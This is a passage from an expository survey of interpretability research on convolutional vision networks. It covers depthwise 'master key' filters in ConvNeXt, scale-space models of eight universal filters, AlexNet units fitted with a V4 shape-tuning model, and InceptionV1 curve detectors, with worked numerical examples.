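The threshold is looser than these percentages make it seem. If the dissimilarity is one minus the cosine, which equals the correlation for filters with zero mean, a filter passes with a correlation of 0.7. The matching shape then accounts for only 49% of the filter's variance. Still, chance cannot explain the matches. A 7×7 filter of independent random weights has a correlation above 0.7 with a given shape about once in 100 million draws, so it would almost never match any shape in a set of even 10,000. Depthwise filters normally start out as independent random weights, so the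 patterns must come from training.

### Moving frozen filters between datasets

If depthwise filters keep converging on the same shapes, filters from one network should work in another. In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues tested whether filters transfer this way in an ordinary convolutional network. They trained it on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the natural objects. Accuracy fell as they copied more layers, and many researchers concluded that filters become more specialised with depth.

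Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny and copied only the depthwise filters. The network reached 86.9% accuracy on natural objects, both when trained normally and when all its depthwise filters were copied from the network trained on man-made objects and frozen. Shuffling the copied filters across layers lowered accuracy to 86.2%, while using only the filters of the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, gave 86.9%. The group proposed that some sets of filters, which they call "master key filters", suit visual data in general, and that depthwise filters tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

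The comparison with 2014 is imperfect because freezing an ordinary layer also freezes the way it mixes channels, while freezing ConvNeXt's depthwise filters leaves about 99% of the network trainable. When Babaiee and colleagues froze the pointwise weights instead, accuracy dropped sharply. A small ConvNeXt trained on food photographs fell from 87.6% to 63.6%, even though the frozen weights came from a network trained on the same photographs. The group suspects that weights which have trained together are hard to separate, so it does not treat the drop as proof that pointwise weights are specialised. ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, also kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 of its convolutional layers copied, so newer training methods and greater depth may explain part of the difference from 2014.

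The group also copied depthwise filters between six smaller datasets. Filters from larger datasets usually worked better, whatever the subject. On a set of cat and dog breeds with 3,680 training images, the network reached 52.4% with frozen filters from its own earlier training and 63.9% with filters learned from hand-drawn sketches. Filters learned from about 2,000 flower photographs reduced accuracy on the food photographs from 87.3% to 79.1%. So the quality of the frozen filters matters even when all the other weights are trained around them, but poor filters reduced accuracy only moderately.

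### The search for eight filters

General filters might still come in thousands of variants. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, asked how few would do. They replaced each learned filter y with a·f + b, where f is the closest template from a small set and a and b are two numbers fitted to that filter by least squares. If f has nine weights with mean f̄, and y has mean ȳ, then

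$$a=\frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)\,y_i}{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2},\qquad b=\bar y-a\bar f .$$

Here is an invented 3×3 example:

```
Template f       Learned y        a·f + b
0  1  0          1   4  1         1   3  1
1  5  1          2  11  3         3  11  3
0  1  0          2   3  0         1   3  1
```

The template has a mean of 1 and the learned filter a mean of 3. The numerator is 40 and the denominator 20, so a = 2 and b = 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. The squared differences between the learned filter and the scaled and shifted template add up to 4, and those between the learned filter and its own mean add up to 84. The template therefore accounts for 1 − 4/84, or about 95%, of the filter's variance.

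Since a can be negative, each template also covers its reverse, such as a dark spot instead of a bright one. Adding b to every weight adds b times the sum of the inputs under the filter to the response, which amounts to mixing in a flat local average. The description therefore includes a ninth, flat shape in addition to the eight filter types.

The templates came from an autoencoder like the one in the clustering study. With 50 evenly spaced templates and no retraining, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny had 75.4% accuracy on ImageNet, down from 83.0%. The group then removed templates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten remained and fell sharply below eight. They took the ten best, added four close variants of each, and ran the search again to get the final eight, which gave 76.7%.

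The choice of templates matters more than their number. Ten evenly spaced templates from the same autoencoder gave only 1.0% accuracy, far below the eight selected by the search. Eight random filters, with a and b fitted in the same way, gave 0.10%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

The search selected the filters using accuracy on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, so the 76.7% for that network partly reflects the selection. The results for other networks are better evidence. With the same eight filters, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8% for ConvNeXt V2 Huge, which has 49,632 filters, and from 82.3% to 76.0% for HorNet Tiny.

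### Formulas for the eight shapes

The eight filters are still tables of 49 learned numbers. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced them with formulas from scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how to represent an image at different degrees of blur. The basic element is a Gaussian blur T for the pixel grid. In one dimension, its weight at n pixels from the centre is

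$$T(n;\sigma)=e^{-\sigma^2} I_n(\sigma^2),$$

where I<sub>n</sub> is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that mathematical software provides. This version has a variance of exactly σ² on the grid. Multiplying a horizontal and a vertical copy gives the two-dimensional blur. The other shapes follow from taking differences between neighbouring weights of T.

| Filters | Idealised shape | Formula | Filters of this type in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny |
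|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Vertical difference of two adjacent pixels, off-centre | δ<sub>y+</sub>T and δ<sub>y−</sub>T | 375 |
| 2 and 4 | Horizontal difference of two adjacent pixels, off-centre | δ<sub>x−</sub>T and δ<sub>x+</sub>T | 299 |
| 5 | Centred horizontal derivative | δ<sub>x</sub>T | 154 |
| 6 | Centred vertical derivative | δ<sub>y</sub>T | 705 |
| 7 | Sharpening filter | 1 − γ∇²T | 915 |
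| 8 | Gaussian blob | T | 4,176 |

In the sharpening formula, 1 stands for a filter that returns its input unchanged. The Laplacian, ∇², is the sum of the four neighbours minus four times the centre, and γ sets its strength.

To choose these forms and estimate σ, Lindeberg and colleagues measured where each learned filter's weights lie and how widely they spread. For a filter h with weights at positions p = (x, y), the spatial mean and variance are

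$$M=\frac{\sum_p p\,|h(p)|}{\sum_p |h(p)|},\qquad V=\frac{\sum_p p\,p^{T}\,|h(p)|}{\sum_p |h(p)|}-M M^{T}.$$

The calculation uses the absolute values of the weights because positive and negative weights would otherwise cancel. V is a 2×2 matrix with the horizontal and vertical variances on its diagonal. The other two entries are large if the filter is slanted. In all eight filters they were at most 0.08 in absolute value, against diagonal entries of 1.25 to 3.85, so none of the filters is slanted. AlexNet's first layer, by contrast, has stripes at many angles.

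The mean separates the off-centre filters from the centred ones. Its offset was between 0.56 and 0.69 pixels for filters 1 to 4 and below 0.1 for filters 5 to 8. For comparison, a difference with weights −1 and +1 on adjacent pixels has its mean halfway between them, at 0.5. For filters 5 and 6, the variance along the derivative was about twice the variance across it, which is the theoretical ratio for the derivative of a Gaussian.

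These measures can mislead, as they do for filter 8. Its central weight is 0.92, the four weights beside it are about 0.15, and most of the others are around −0.04. The formula gives a horizontal variance of 2.38, which would mean a σ of about 1.5 and a wide blur. But about 90% of this variance comes from the columns two or three pixels from the centre, because the formula multiplies their tiny weights by 4 or 9.

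Lindeberg and colleagues made two corrections. They removed the constant background of about −0.04, and they recomputed the variance with each weight multiplied by a Gaussian window of σ = 1, which suppresses the periphery. The horizontal variance fell to 0.152. A Gaussian seen through a window of its own width has half its original variance, so their simplest estimate is

$$\hat\sigma=\sqrt{2\times 0.152}\approx 0.55 .$$

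This assumes a continuous image and a window as wide as the filter, and neither assumption holds here. The second method, Method B, instead finds the σ at which T has the same variance as the learned filter on the same pixel grid and through the same window. That σ is 0.609, and putting it into the Bessel formula does give a variance of 0.152.

A blob with σ = 0.609 hardly blurs, with about 51% of its weight on the central pixel and about 9% on each of the four beside it. Most filters in the network are closest to this type, so they apparently mainly pass a channel on almost unchanged. But the count of 4,176 may include poor matches, because every filter is assigned to its nearest type with no quality threshold. When the researchers let training adjust the widths, the blobs' σ values also varied widely, with a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.5.

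The formulas fit some of the eight filters better than others. Across six fitting methods, the estimates of σ for filter 8 stayed between 0.54 and 0.64, but those of the vertical σ for filter 4 ranged from 0 to 0.46. An ideal horizontal derivative does not respond to a vertical brightness ramp, but filter 2 responded to one 29% as strongly as to a horizontal ramp.

### Replacing the filters and training around them

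The researchers tested the formulas in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny on ImageNet in two ways. In a replacement test, they swapped every learned depthwise filter for the best a·f + b and changed nothing else. In the second test, they initialized the filters with the eight shapes, froze them, and trained the other weights for 300 epochs (passes through the training images).

| Depthwise filters | Other weights | ImageNet accuracy |
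|---|---|---|
| Learned | Unchanged | 83.0% |
| Eight filters from the search | Unchanged | 76.7% |
| Eight idealised shapes (Method B) | Unchanged | 65.70% |
| Eight random filters | Unchanged | 0.10% |
| Learned | Trained | 82.79% |
| Eight filters from the search, frozen | Trained | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised shapes, frozen | Trained | 82.55% |

In the first four rows, accuracy falls by about 6 points when eight learned filters replace the original thousands, and by another 11 when eight formulas replace the learned filters. The irregularities that the formulas smooth away therefore matter a good deal to the network as it was originally trained. But accuracy with the formulas is still 65.70%, far above that with random filters, so the formulas capture a large part of what the learned filters do.

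Method B was the best of six ways to set σ. The others gave between 60.97% and 63.96%. One of them, a direct least-squares fit to the normalised learned filter with separate horizontal and vertical widths, reached only 62.33%, so a closer fit to the weights did not produce a better substitute.

The frozen network in the last row is only a quarter of a point less accurate than the original. The main reason for the gap between 65.70% and 82.55% is that about 99% of the network's weights could adapt to the new filters in the second test. Those weights started from a copy of the network that had already trained, with learnable depthwise filters, to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Lindeberg and colleagues also gave each channel the filter type closest to the one it had in a fully trained network, so the frozen network inherited that network's arrangement of filter types. The arrangement may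 not matter much, since shuffling filters across layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points in the transfer experiment.

As with the fixed Gabor banks, the frozen result shows that these eight shapes are enough to build an accurate network, but not that they describe the original network's features. Lindeberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that scale-space filters approximate the learned filters very well. The replacement test checks that conclusion more directly because it involves no retraining, and in that test the idealised shapes lowered accuracy by 17 points.

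A frozen random bank would make the last two rows easier to interpret, but neither group's frozen-filter comparison includes one. The 0.10% for random filters comes from the test without retraining. Chowers and Weiss found that later layers can compensate almost completely for frozen random filters in the first layer of VGG on small images. The food experiment is the closest substitute for a random bank, and there filters learned from too few images lowered accuracy by about 8 points. This suggests that a random bank in ConvNeXt would do worse than the eight shapes, but not by how much.

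The eight filters helped most where training data was scarce. Trained on 3,680 images of cat and dog breeds, the small ConvNeXt reached 66.4% accuracy with the eight filters frozen, compared with 36.3% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the frozen filters did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 96.3% against 96.9%. An earlier workshop paper, *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024), reported that networks with eight frozen filters lost little accuracy on ImageNet.

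### Networks built from Gaussian derivatives

Some researchers had built networks from such formulas before anyone found them in trained ones. In Gaussian derivative networks, which Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues introduced in 2016, each filter is a weighted sum of derivatives of a Gaussian, usually up to the second or third order and at a single width. Training sets the weights of this sum rather than the filter's individual spatial weights. Later versions also learn the width. In 2025, Perzanowski and Lindeberg found that such networks learn very narrow Gaussians, much like those in the eight filters.

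Lindeberg and colleagues use the eight filters to suggest changes to these networks, such as two widths per layer, an undifferentiated Gaussian, and a sharpening term. They also explain why horizontal and vertical filters may be enough. The derivative in any direction φ is cos φ times the horizontal derivative plus sin φ times the vertical one. The off-centre filters can supply second derivatives as well, because

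$$\delta_{xx}=\delta_{x+}-\delta_{x-}.$$

For three neighbouring values 2, 5 and 4, the right-hand difference is −1 and the left-hand difference is 3. Subtracting the left from the right gives −4, the same as 2 − 2×5 + 4. The only second-order derivative missing from the set is the mixed horizontal and vertical one, which they propose as a ninth filter.

They acknowledge a gap in this argument. The pointwise step adds maps from different channels, so it never combines the horizontal and vertical derivatives of the same map. The argument can therefore hold only loosely, for the whole population of filters.

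### Why a filter's shape does not tell what a deep unit responds to

In the first layer, a horizontal derivative filter responds to a change in brightness from left to right. In the fifteenth block, the same 49 weights apply to a map that earlier layers computed. Suppose this map has the value 8 wherever the image shows fur and 0 elsewhere, and one row is 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8. A centred derivative with weights −½, 0, ½ gives 4 at the two positions on either side of the border and 0 at the others. The unit responds to the left edge of a furry region, even if the fur and the background are equally bright. A blob filter on the same map makes the unit respond to fur.

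The meaning of a deep unit therefore depends on the pointwise weights before it, which the eight types do not describe. The types describe how a layer compares or blends neighbouring positions within each channel. This is also why they apply equally well at every depth, since edges, spots and small shifts occur in a feature map that responds to fur just as they do in a photograph.

*Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) provides evidence that deep depthwise units do respond to complex things. It applied network dissection to a 26-layer network with depthwise-separable convolutions. This method compares the places where a unit responds strongly with regions that people have labelled as containing a certain texture, object part or object. In the 18th, 20th and 22nd layers, some depthwise units matched parts or whole objects, while the pointwise units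 matched only textures. A unit may also respond to things that nobody labelled.

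## AlexNet units tested with shapes from monkey vision experiments

We can't tell from the eight filter types what a deep unit responds to. One way to find out is to show it many images, as neuroscientists do with neurons. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) did this with AlexNet in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They showed the network a set of shapes designed for recording from monkey neurons and fitted its responses with a model that already described those neurons.

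Those neurons were in area V4. *Visual Functions of Primate Area V4* (Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim, 2020) describes this area as a middle stage of the pathway that a macaque's brain uses to recognise objects.

### Silhouettes and a model of their outlines

Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, built the shapes by joining convex and concave pieces of boundary into closed outlines, such as crescents, teardrops, triangles and stars. Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet 51 of these shapes as white silhouettes on black, each at up to eight rotations. Some shapes look the same at more than one rotation, so the set has 362 images rather than 408.

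Each of the 109 V4 neurons in the 2001 study responded to very different shapes that usually shared one feature at one place on the outline. For example, one neuron responded to crescents, triangles and four-pronged shapes if they had a sharp corner near the bottom left.

Pasupathy and Connor expressed this in the angular position and curvature (APC) model. It treats a shape as a list of boundary elements. Element j of shape i has a curvature c<sub>ij</sub> and an angular position a<sub>ij</sub>, measured from the centre of the shape, with 0° on the right and 90° at the top. The predicted response is

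$$R_i=k\,\max_j\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right]$$

Each exponential is a bell curve with a maximum of 1. The preferred curvature is μ<sub>c</sub> and the preferred position is μ<sub>a</sub>. σ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>a</sub> set how quickly the response falls as curvature and position move away from these values, and k sets the overall strength. Curvature runs from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp corner. A corner's raw curvature s is infinite, so Pasupathy and Connor mapped raw values into this range with c = 2/(1 + e<sup>−0.125s</sup>) − 1.

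One of the shapes has three sharp corners, joined by three inward curves. The table shows the calculation of the prediction for this shape and Conv2-113, a unit in AlexNet's second convolutional layer. The unit's fitted values are μ<sub>c</sub> = 0.9, σ<sub>c</sub> = 0.39, μ<sub>a</sub> = 134° and σ<sub>a</sub> = 22°. The positions of the inward curves are estimated as halfway between the corners.

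| Boundary element | Curvature | Position | Curvature factor | Position factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, upper left | 1.0 | 135° | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Corner, lower left | 1.0 | 225° | 0.97 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Corner, right | 1.0 | 0° | 0.97 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Inward curve, left | −0.3 | 180° | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Inward curve, upper right | −0.1 | 68° | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
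| Inward curve, lower right | −0.1 | 293° | 0.04 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The largest product is 0.97, so the model predicts a response of 0.97k, close to the maximum. Rotating the shape 45° counter-clockwise moves its upper-left corner to 180°, which is 46° from the preferred position. The corner's product falls to 0.11, and no other element has a larger one, so the predicted response drops to about a ninth of its previous value.

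The rest of the outline has no effect on the prediction because the formula keeps only the largest product. This is a simplification even for the neurons. When Pasupathy and Connor also included the curvature on either side of each element, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses rose from 0.46 to 0.57. Adding a second feature to that extended model significantly improved the fit for 80 of the 109 neurons, and for 29 of them the second feature reduced the response.

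### How well the model fits in each layer

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8, whose units each receive input from the entire previous layer. FC8 has one unit for each of the 1,000 classes. Receptive fields grow from 11 pixels across in Conv1 to 163 in Conv5, and they cover the whole image in the fully connected layers. Pospisil and colleagues made the largest shape 32 pixels wide, so the shapes fit inside the receptive fields of every layer except Conv1. They tested only the central units of each convolutional layer because the layer uses the same weights at every position.

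Across all layers, 13% of units did not respond to any shape and 7% responded to only one image, so these units were of no use for this analysis. Pospisil and colleagues excluded units whose response sparsity fell outside the range of the V4 neurons in the comparison. For each remaining unit, they tried 65,536 combinations of the four tuning parameters and kept the one with the highest correlation, r, between predicted and actual responses. For Conv2-113, r was 0.76, so the fit explained 58% of the variance.

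They plot the distribution of r in each layer but do not count the well-fitted units. Conv1 had by far the lowest values because most shapes overfilled its receptive fields. In each layer from Conv2 to FC8, the median was somewhat higher than the V4 neurons' median of 0.48, and the fits improved modestly with depth. However, an r of 0.48 accounts for only 23% of the variance, so the model leaves most of the variation in a typical unit's responses unexplained, as it does for a typical neuron.

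The raw medians overstate how well AlexNet compares with V4, because a neuron's response varies between showings of the same image and each image was shown only three to five times, whereas AlexNet's responses contain no noise. After a correction for noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any AlexNet layer. On the other hand, Pasupathy and Connor often skipped neurons that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of bars, so their sample favours the model. *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations* (2026) found that a considerable proportion of V4's excitatory neurons were selective for contour shape, while the inhibitory neurons were selective mainly for bar orientation.

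A search through 65,536 models might find a good fit by luck. To check, Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the images and refitted the model. They report that r was then below 0.07 for 99% of units. This seems too low, since with 362 images even a single unrelated model would exceed 0.07 about 9% of the time. But the best of 65,536 chance correlations should seldom be much above 0.25, so luck does not explain fits of 0.5 or more.

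The baseline was an AlexNet with random weights. In this network, 14% of units had an r above 0.5, compared with roughly half in the trained network, judging by the medians. No untrained unit reached the highest values found in the trained network or in V4. Training therefore contributes a good deal, but an r of 0.5 for a single unit is weak evidence of learning, because about one in seven untrained units exceeds it.

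The best single AlexNet unit also describes a V4 neuron about as well as the APC model does. Pospisil and colleagues fitted the five-parameter APC model to four-fifths of each neuron's responses, chose the best of AlexNet's 22,096 units using the same data, and tested both on the remaining fifth. The APC model predicted 56 neurons better and an AlexNet unit predicted 53 better, and the difference was significant for only 21 neurons.

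### Tolerance to shifts in position

A V4 neuron that prefers a corner at the upper left of a shape keeps roughly the same preference when the whole shape moves within its receptive field. To test this in AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues moved the set horizontally in steps of two pixels, over 51 positions. They summarised the results in an index of translation invariance,

$$TI=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)}{\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)},$$

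where p<sub>i</sub> is the list of responses to all shapes at position i. The index is 1 if the pattern of responses stays the same apart from its strength, and 0 if responses at different positions are uncorrelated. It gives more weight to positions with strong responses. Suppose that the responses have standard deviations of 10, 10 and 1 at three positions, that the first two positions correlate at 0.9, and that the third correlates with neither. The average correlation is 0.3, but TI is 90/(100 + 10 + 10) = 0.75.

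Conv2-113 fits the APC model well, but its shape preference changes with position. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but the correlation with the responses at the centre was close to zero. Its TI is nevertheless 0.70, so a value of this size does not indicate much tolerance to shifts.

Tolerance increased strongly with depth, unlike the quality of the APC fits. In Conv4, the correlation fell more slowly with distance, and in FC7 it hardly fell at all, even for shifts larger than the shapes. Only the last four layers, Conv5 to FC8, had median TI values close to or above the median of 39 V4 neurons from a separate study. *Evaluating and Interpreting a Convolutional Neural Net as a Model of V4* (2017), an earlier conference abstract from the same group, had already reported that APC-like units occur in all layers but are tolerant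 to position only in the later ones.

Tolerance was lower in the untrained network than in the trained one, and the difference was larger than for the APC fits. Units in the untrained network's fully connected layers very rarely had a TI above the trained network's median for the same layers.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published its editors' letter alongside the paper. The editors call the analysis solid but question what it adds, because they see the result as almost inevitable. Their reasons are that monkeys and networks both learn from natural images, that many studies had already shown that object borders matter to vision, and that convolutional networks are designed to tolerate shifts.

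The objection about shifts confuses two properties. Convolution guarantees that when a shape moves, its responses move to another position in the output map, but not that the unit at the centre of the map keeps responding in the same way. AlexNet's pooling does provide some of that tolerance, because it keeps the largest of nine neighbouring responses. But the untrained network has the same convolution and pooling, and its tolerance was much lower. Pospisil and colleagues made this argument, which is convincing, and added that earlier studies of networks had disagreed about whether invariance increases with depth.

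Results from the untrained network show that tolerance depends on the weights, but they don't establish that it depends on learning to recognise objects. None of the papers in this exchange tested a network trained on random labels, as Chowers and Weiss did for the first layer, so the role of the labels is still unknown.

The authors' answer on borders is less decisive. They argue that critics could have called a failed comparison unsurprising too, because the monkeys grew up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's object categories, AlexNet has no feedback connections, and neuroscientists do not agree on what V4 does. This is a fair reason to find the result interesting, but it does not support the claim that the units respond to borders, which depends on how they respond to photographs.

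### From silhouettes to photographs

The APC model needs a list of boundary elements for one closed shape, which a photograph does not provide. It therefore cannot predict a unit's response to a photograph, and researchers cannot substitute it for a unit to measure the network's accuracy. Pospisil and colleagues made a qualitative check using the ten units in each layer that best combined a good APC fit with tolerance to shifts. They found which of 50,000 photographs produced the strongest responses in these units, then traced each response back through the strongest connections to see which parts of the picture caused it.

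| Unit | r | Feature preferred by the fitted model | TI | Photographs with the strongest responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | Sharp corner at the upper left | 0.70 | Lines at one angle |
| Conv3-020 | 0.68 | Medium outward curve, almost anywhere | 0.90 | Upper borders of bright things, such as flames |
| Conv4-203 | 0.71 | Gentle outward curve, almost anywhere | 0.77 | Vehicle wheels |
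| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | Sharp corner at the top | 0.89 | Wolf ears and steeples |
| FC7-3591 | 0.78 | Shallow inward curve near the top | 0.89 | Starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears |

The summary of Conv5-144 carries over well, and so does that of Conv4-203, since a wheel has the same curvature all the way round. Lines at one angle excite Conv2-113, however, and texture running across that angle suppresses it, so the silhouettes with a point at the upper left excited it only because they contain long edges at the angle it responds to. A plain orientation detector can therefore fit the APC model with an r of 0.76. Pasupathy and Connor had fitted a rival model based on edge orientation to the neurons, and it did much worse, with a median r of 0.21. Pospisil and colleagues did not fit such a model to AlexNet's units.

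The fit for Conv3-020 is also misleading about position. Its parameters (μ<sub>a</sub> = 224°, σ<sub>a</sub> = 171°) give a position factor of 0.74 at the top of a shape and 0.96 at the bottom, a slight preference for lower borders, but in photographs the unit responds most to upper borders. Pospisil and colleagues still regard the units in Conv3 to Conv5 as good working models of V4, because these units often respond most to photographs of object borders. Some of them respond to whole circles, and InceptionV1 has related units that detect curves.

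Shape explains only part of the responses of units in the fully connected layers. The best photograph produced a response four to five times as large as the best silhouette did in FC6 and FC7, and more than eight times as large in FC8. These ratios are somewhat inflated, because the best of 50,000 photographs will usually produce a larger response than the best of 362 silhouettes, even in a unit that responds equally well to both kinds of image. When only 362 photographs were used, the range of responses to silhouettes was still only a third to a half of the range for photographs from FC6 onwards. The FC8 units for red wolves and ping-pong balls respond more strongly to shapes that suit their classes, but colour, texture and background probably contribute much of their response.

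The silhouettes also limit what the model can describe in V4. A filled shape and its outline have the same boundary elements, so the APC model predicts the same response to both. But according to *Neural Encoding of Edge and Surface Properties in Macaque Visual Area V4*, earlier recordings showed that V4 neurons differ widely in how they respond to filled and outlined shapes. *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4* (Kim, Bair and Pasupathy, 2019) reports a continuum of neurons, from those tuned strongly to boundary curvature to those tuned strongly to texture.

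Models that are far less compact than the APC model better predict how V4 neurons respond to natural images. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) predicted these responses from the features of 23 trained networks, and networks trained on classification tasks gave the best predictions. These models are more accurate because they draw on many learned features at once, but they lack the short description in terms of curvature and position that made the APC model useful.

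## The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Pospisil and colleagues fitted one formula to thousands of AlexNet units, but it left most of the variation in a typical unit's responses unexplained. A group at OpenAI instead spent months studying ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries that face a particular way and have a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call them curve detectors in *Zoom In*.

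The group chose curves because researchers disagree about what deeper units detect. Most accept that first layers contain edge filters, but many doubt that deeper units detect things such as ears or faces, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw with a program. Unlike a line, a curve looks different after a 180° rotation, so its orientations cover the full 360°.

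### Feature visualisation

Unlike training, feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts an image. It starts from a plain or random image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's response (the gradient), adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the response, and repeats.

For the filter with rows −1, 0, 1, the gradient is the filter's weights. Suppose the program starts with a 3×3 patch in which every pixel is 50, and pixels can range from 0 to 100. A step of 10 lowers the left column to 40 and raises the right column to 60, which increases the response from 0 to 60. After five steps the columns are 0, 50 and 100, which form a vertical edge, and the response is 300, the highest that this range allows. For a deeper unit, the gradient changes from step to step because different earlier units pass their ReLU thresholds, so the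 final image can contain patterns that no single grid of weights would show.

The images generated for all ten units showed curves. They still did when the group added a term that rewards variety within a set of images. These more varied images also had strongly contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve and short lines at right angles to it. The group calls the lines "combing", a feature that the label "curve detector" does not cover. They considered several explanations for it, including that real curves often have such lines, as on wheels and clock faces, but did not clearly favour any.

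A visualisation shows only what produces an extreme response. Suppose a unit's response is the larger of two scores, a curve score that can reach 20 and a fur score that can reach 8. The image that produces the highest response will contain a curve but may contain no fur. If fur is a hundred times as common as clean curves in photographs, though, most of the unit's activity will come from fur.

In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualisations showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the networks responded to natural images. They also found that unaltered networks process visualisations very differently from natural images. So a visualisation is a good source of hypotheses about a unit, but researchers have to test those hypotheses on other images.

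### Photographs and hand labels

The OpenAI group tested one of the ten units, 3b:379, most thoroughly. It responds positively in 11% of cases across ImageNet, and larger responses are exponentially rarer. The group sampled images at every level of response, including the negative values that ReLU would set to zero. The strongest responses came from curves like the one in the visualisation, and weak positive ones came from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect. Responses near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and some came from curves about 45° away from the preferred orientation. Curves turned further than that produced the most negative values.

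Judging such collections by eye can lead people to see what they expect, so Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. He labeled each image as a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve (turned by more than 45°), or unrelated. The sample had a fixed number of images from each range of responses. When the group compared his labels with the responses, the categories separated clearly.

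Sampling equally from each band hides how rare strong responses are. To correct for this, the group weighted each level of response by how often it occurs. For example, a unit that gives 10 in 10% of cases, 500 in 0.5% and 0 otherwise has an average response of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, and the rare strong responses supply 71% of it. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

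The other 45% comes from images that Cammarata labelled as something else. The group attributes it to labelling errors and to noisy images that happen to excite the unit. As evidence, they used feature visualisation to draw what had excited the unit in some of these images, and the drawings showed faint curves that the labelling had missed. This check is not fully independent, because it draws the patterns that excite the units feeding into 3b:379. Many of those units are line and curve detectors, so the method tends to produce curves.

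The labels support the claim that a strong response almost always means a curve, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many curves the unit misses. Most of the images labelled as curves produced weak or zero responses, because such responses are so much more common. The group thought labelling errors would dominate any estimate of the missed share, so they did not publish one.

### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

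The group drew curves of varying radius and orientation, because photographs don't come with these measurements. The best drawings raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. The units responded to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations. The range of orientations was wider for tighter curves, because they contain more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

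The AlexNet unit Conv2-113 fitted a model of curvature well but turned out to respond to lines at one angle. To check whether InceptionV1's curve detectors did the same, the OpenAI group showed them two straight lines meeting at a corner. The detectors responded when either line ran along the tangent of their preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole corner resembled that curve. Their response rose at each stage as the corner was gradually rounded into an arc. They also respond partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, but they clearly respond to more than line orientation.

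In the same drawings, some changes in radius or orientation that a person would barely notice moved the response by several standard deviations. The tuning is therefore smooth only on a coarse scale, and predictions from a short summary such as "curves of radius 60 facing up" will be badly wrong for some images.

To compare units, the group took photographs that excited one detector and rotated them. As a photograph turned, that detector's response fell gradually and the next detector began to respond. Each tuning curve was a single bell-shaped bump. The ten units are spread unevenly over 360°, with two large gaps among the upward orientations and smaller ones at the opposite side. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps. Even spacing would put the ten units 36° apart, which is close enough to cover every orientation if each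 one responds up to about 45° from its preference.

Drawn curves can also make a unit seem simpler than it is. When tested with them, unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. In photographs, the unit responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. These rims contain all three angles, so the unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

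### Causality, generality and purity

The statement that a unit detects curves combines several claims, and the group defends them separately.

The *causality* claim, the best supported of the three, is that the curve itself produces the response, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 show clocks, so photographs alone can't rule out that it detects clocks. Feature visualisation and drawn curves can rule this out, because feature visualisation adds only what raises the response, and a drawn arc contains no clock.

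*Generality* means that the unit responds to curves whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. Tests with the drawings, in which the experimenter can change one property at a time, mostly support this claim, though sudden changes in response between nearly identical drawings count against it.

*Purity* means that the unit has no second function. The relevant evidence comes from the hand-labelled photographs and the visualisations made with the diversity term. Purity is the hardest claim to establish because no finite set of images can rule out a rare second stimulus, and 45% of the output of 3b:379 came from images without a curve label. Olah and colleagues claim only that any other stimuli are rare or produce weaker responses.

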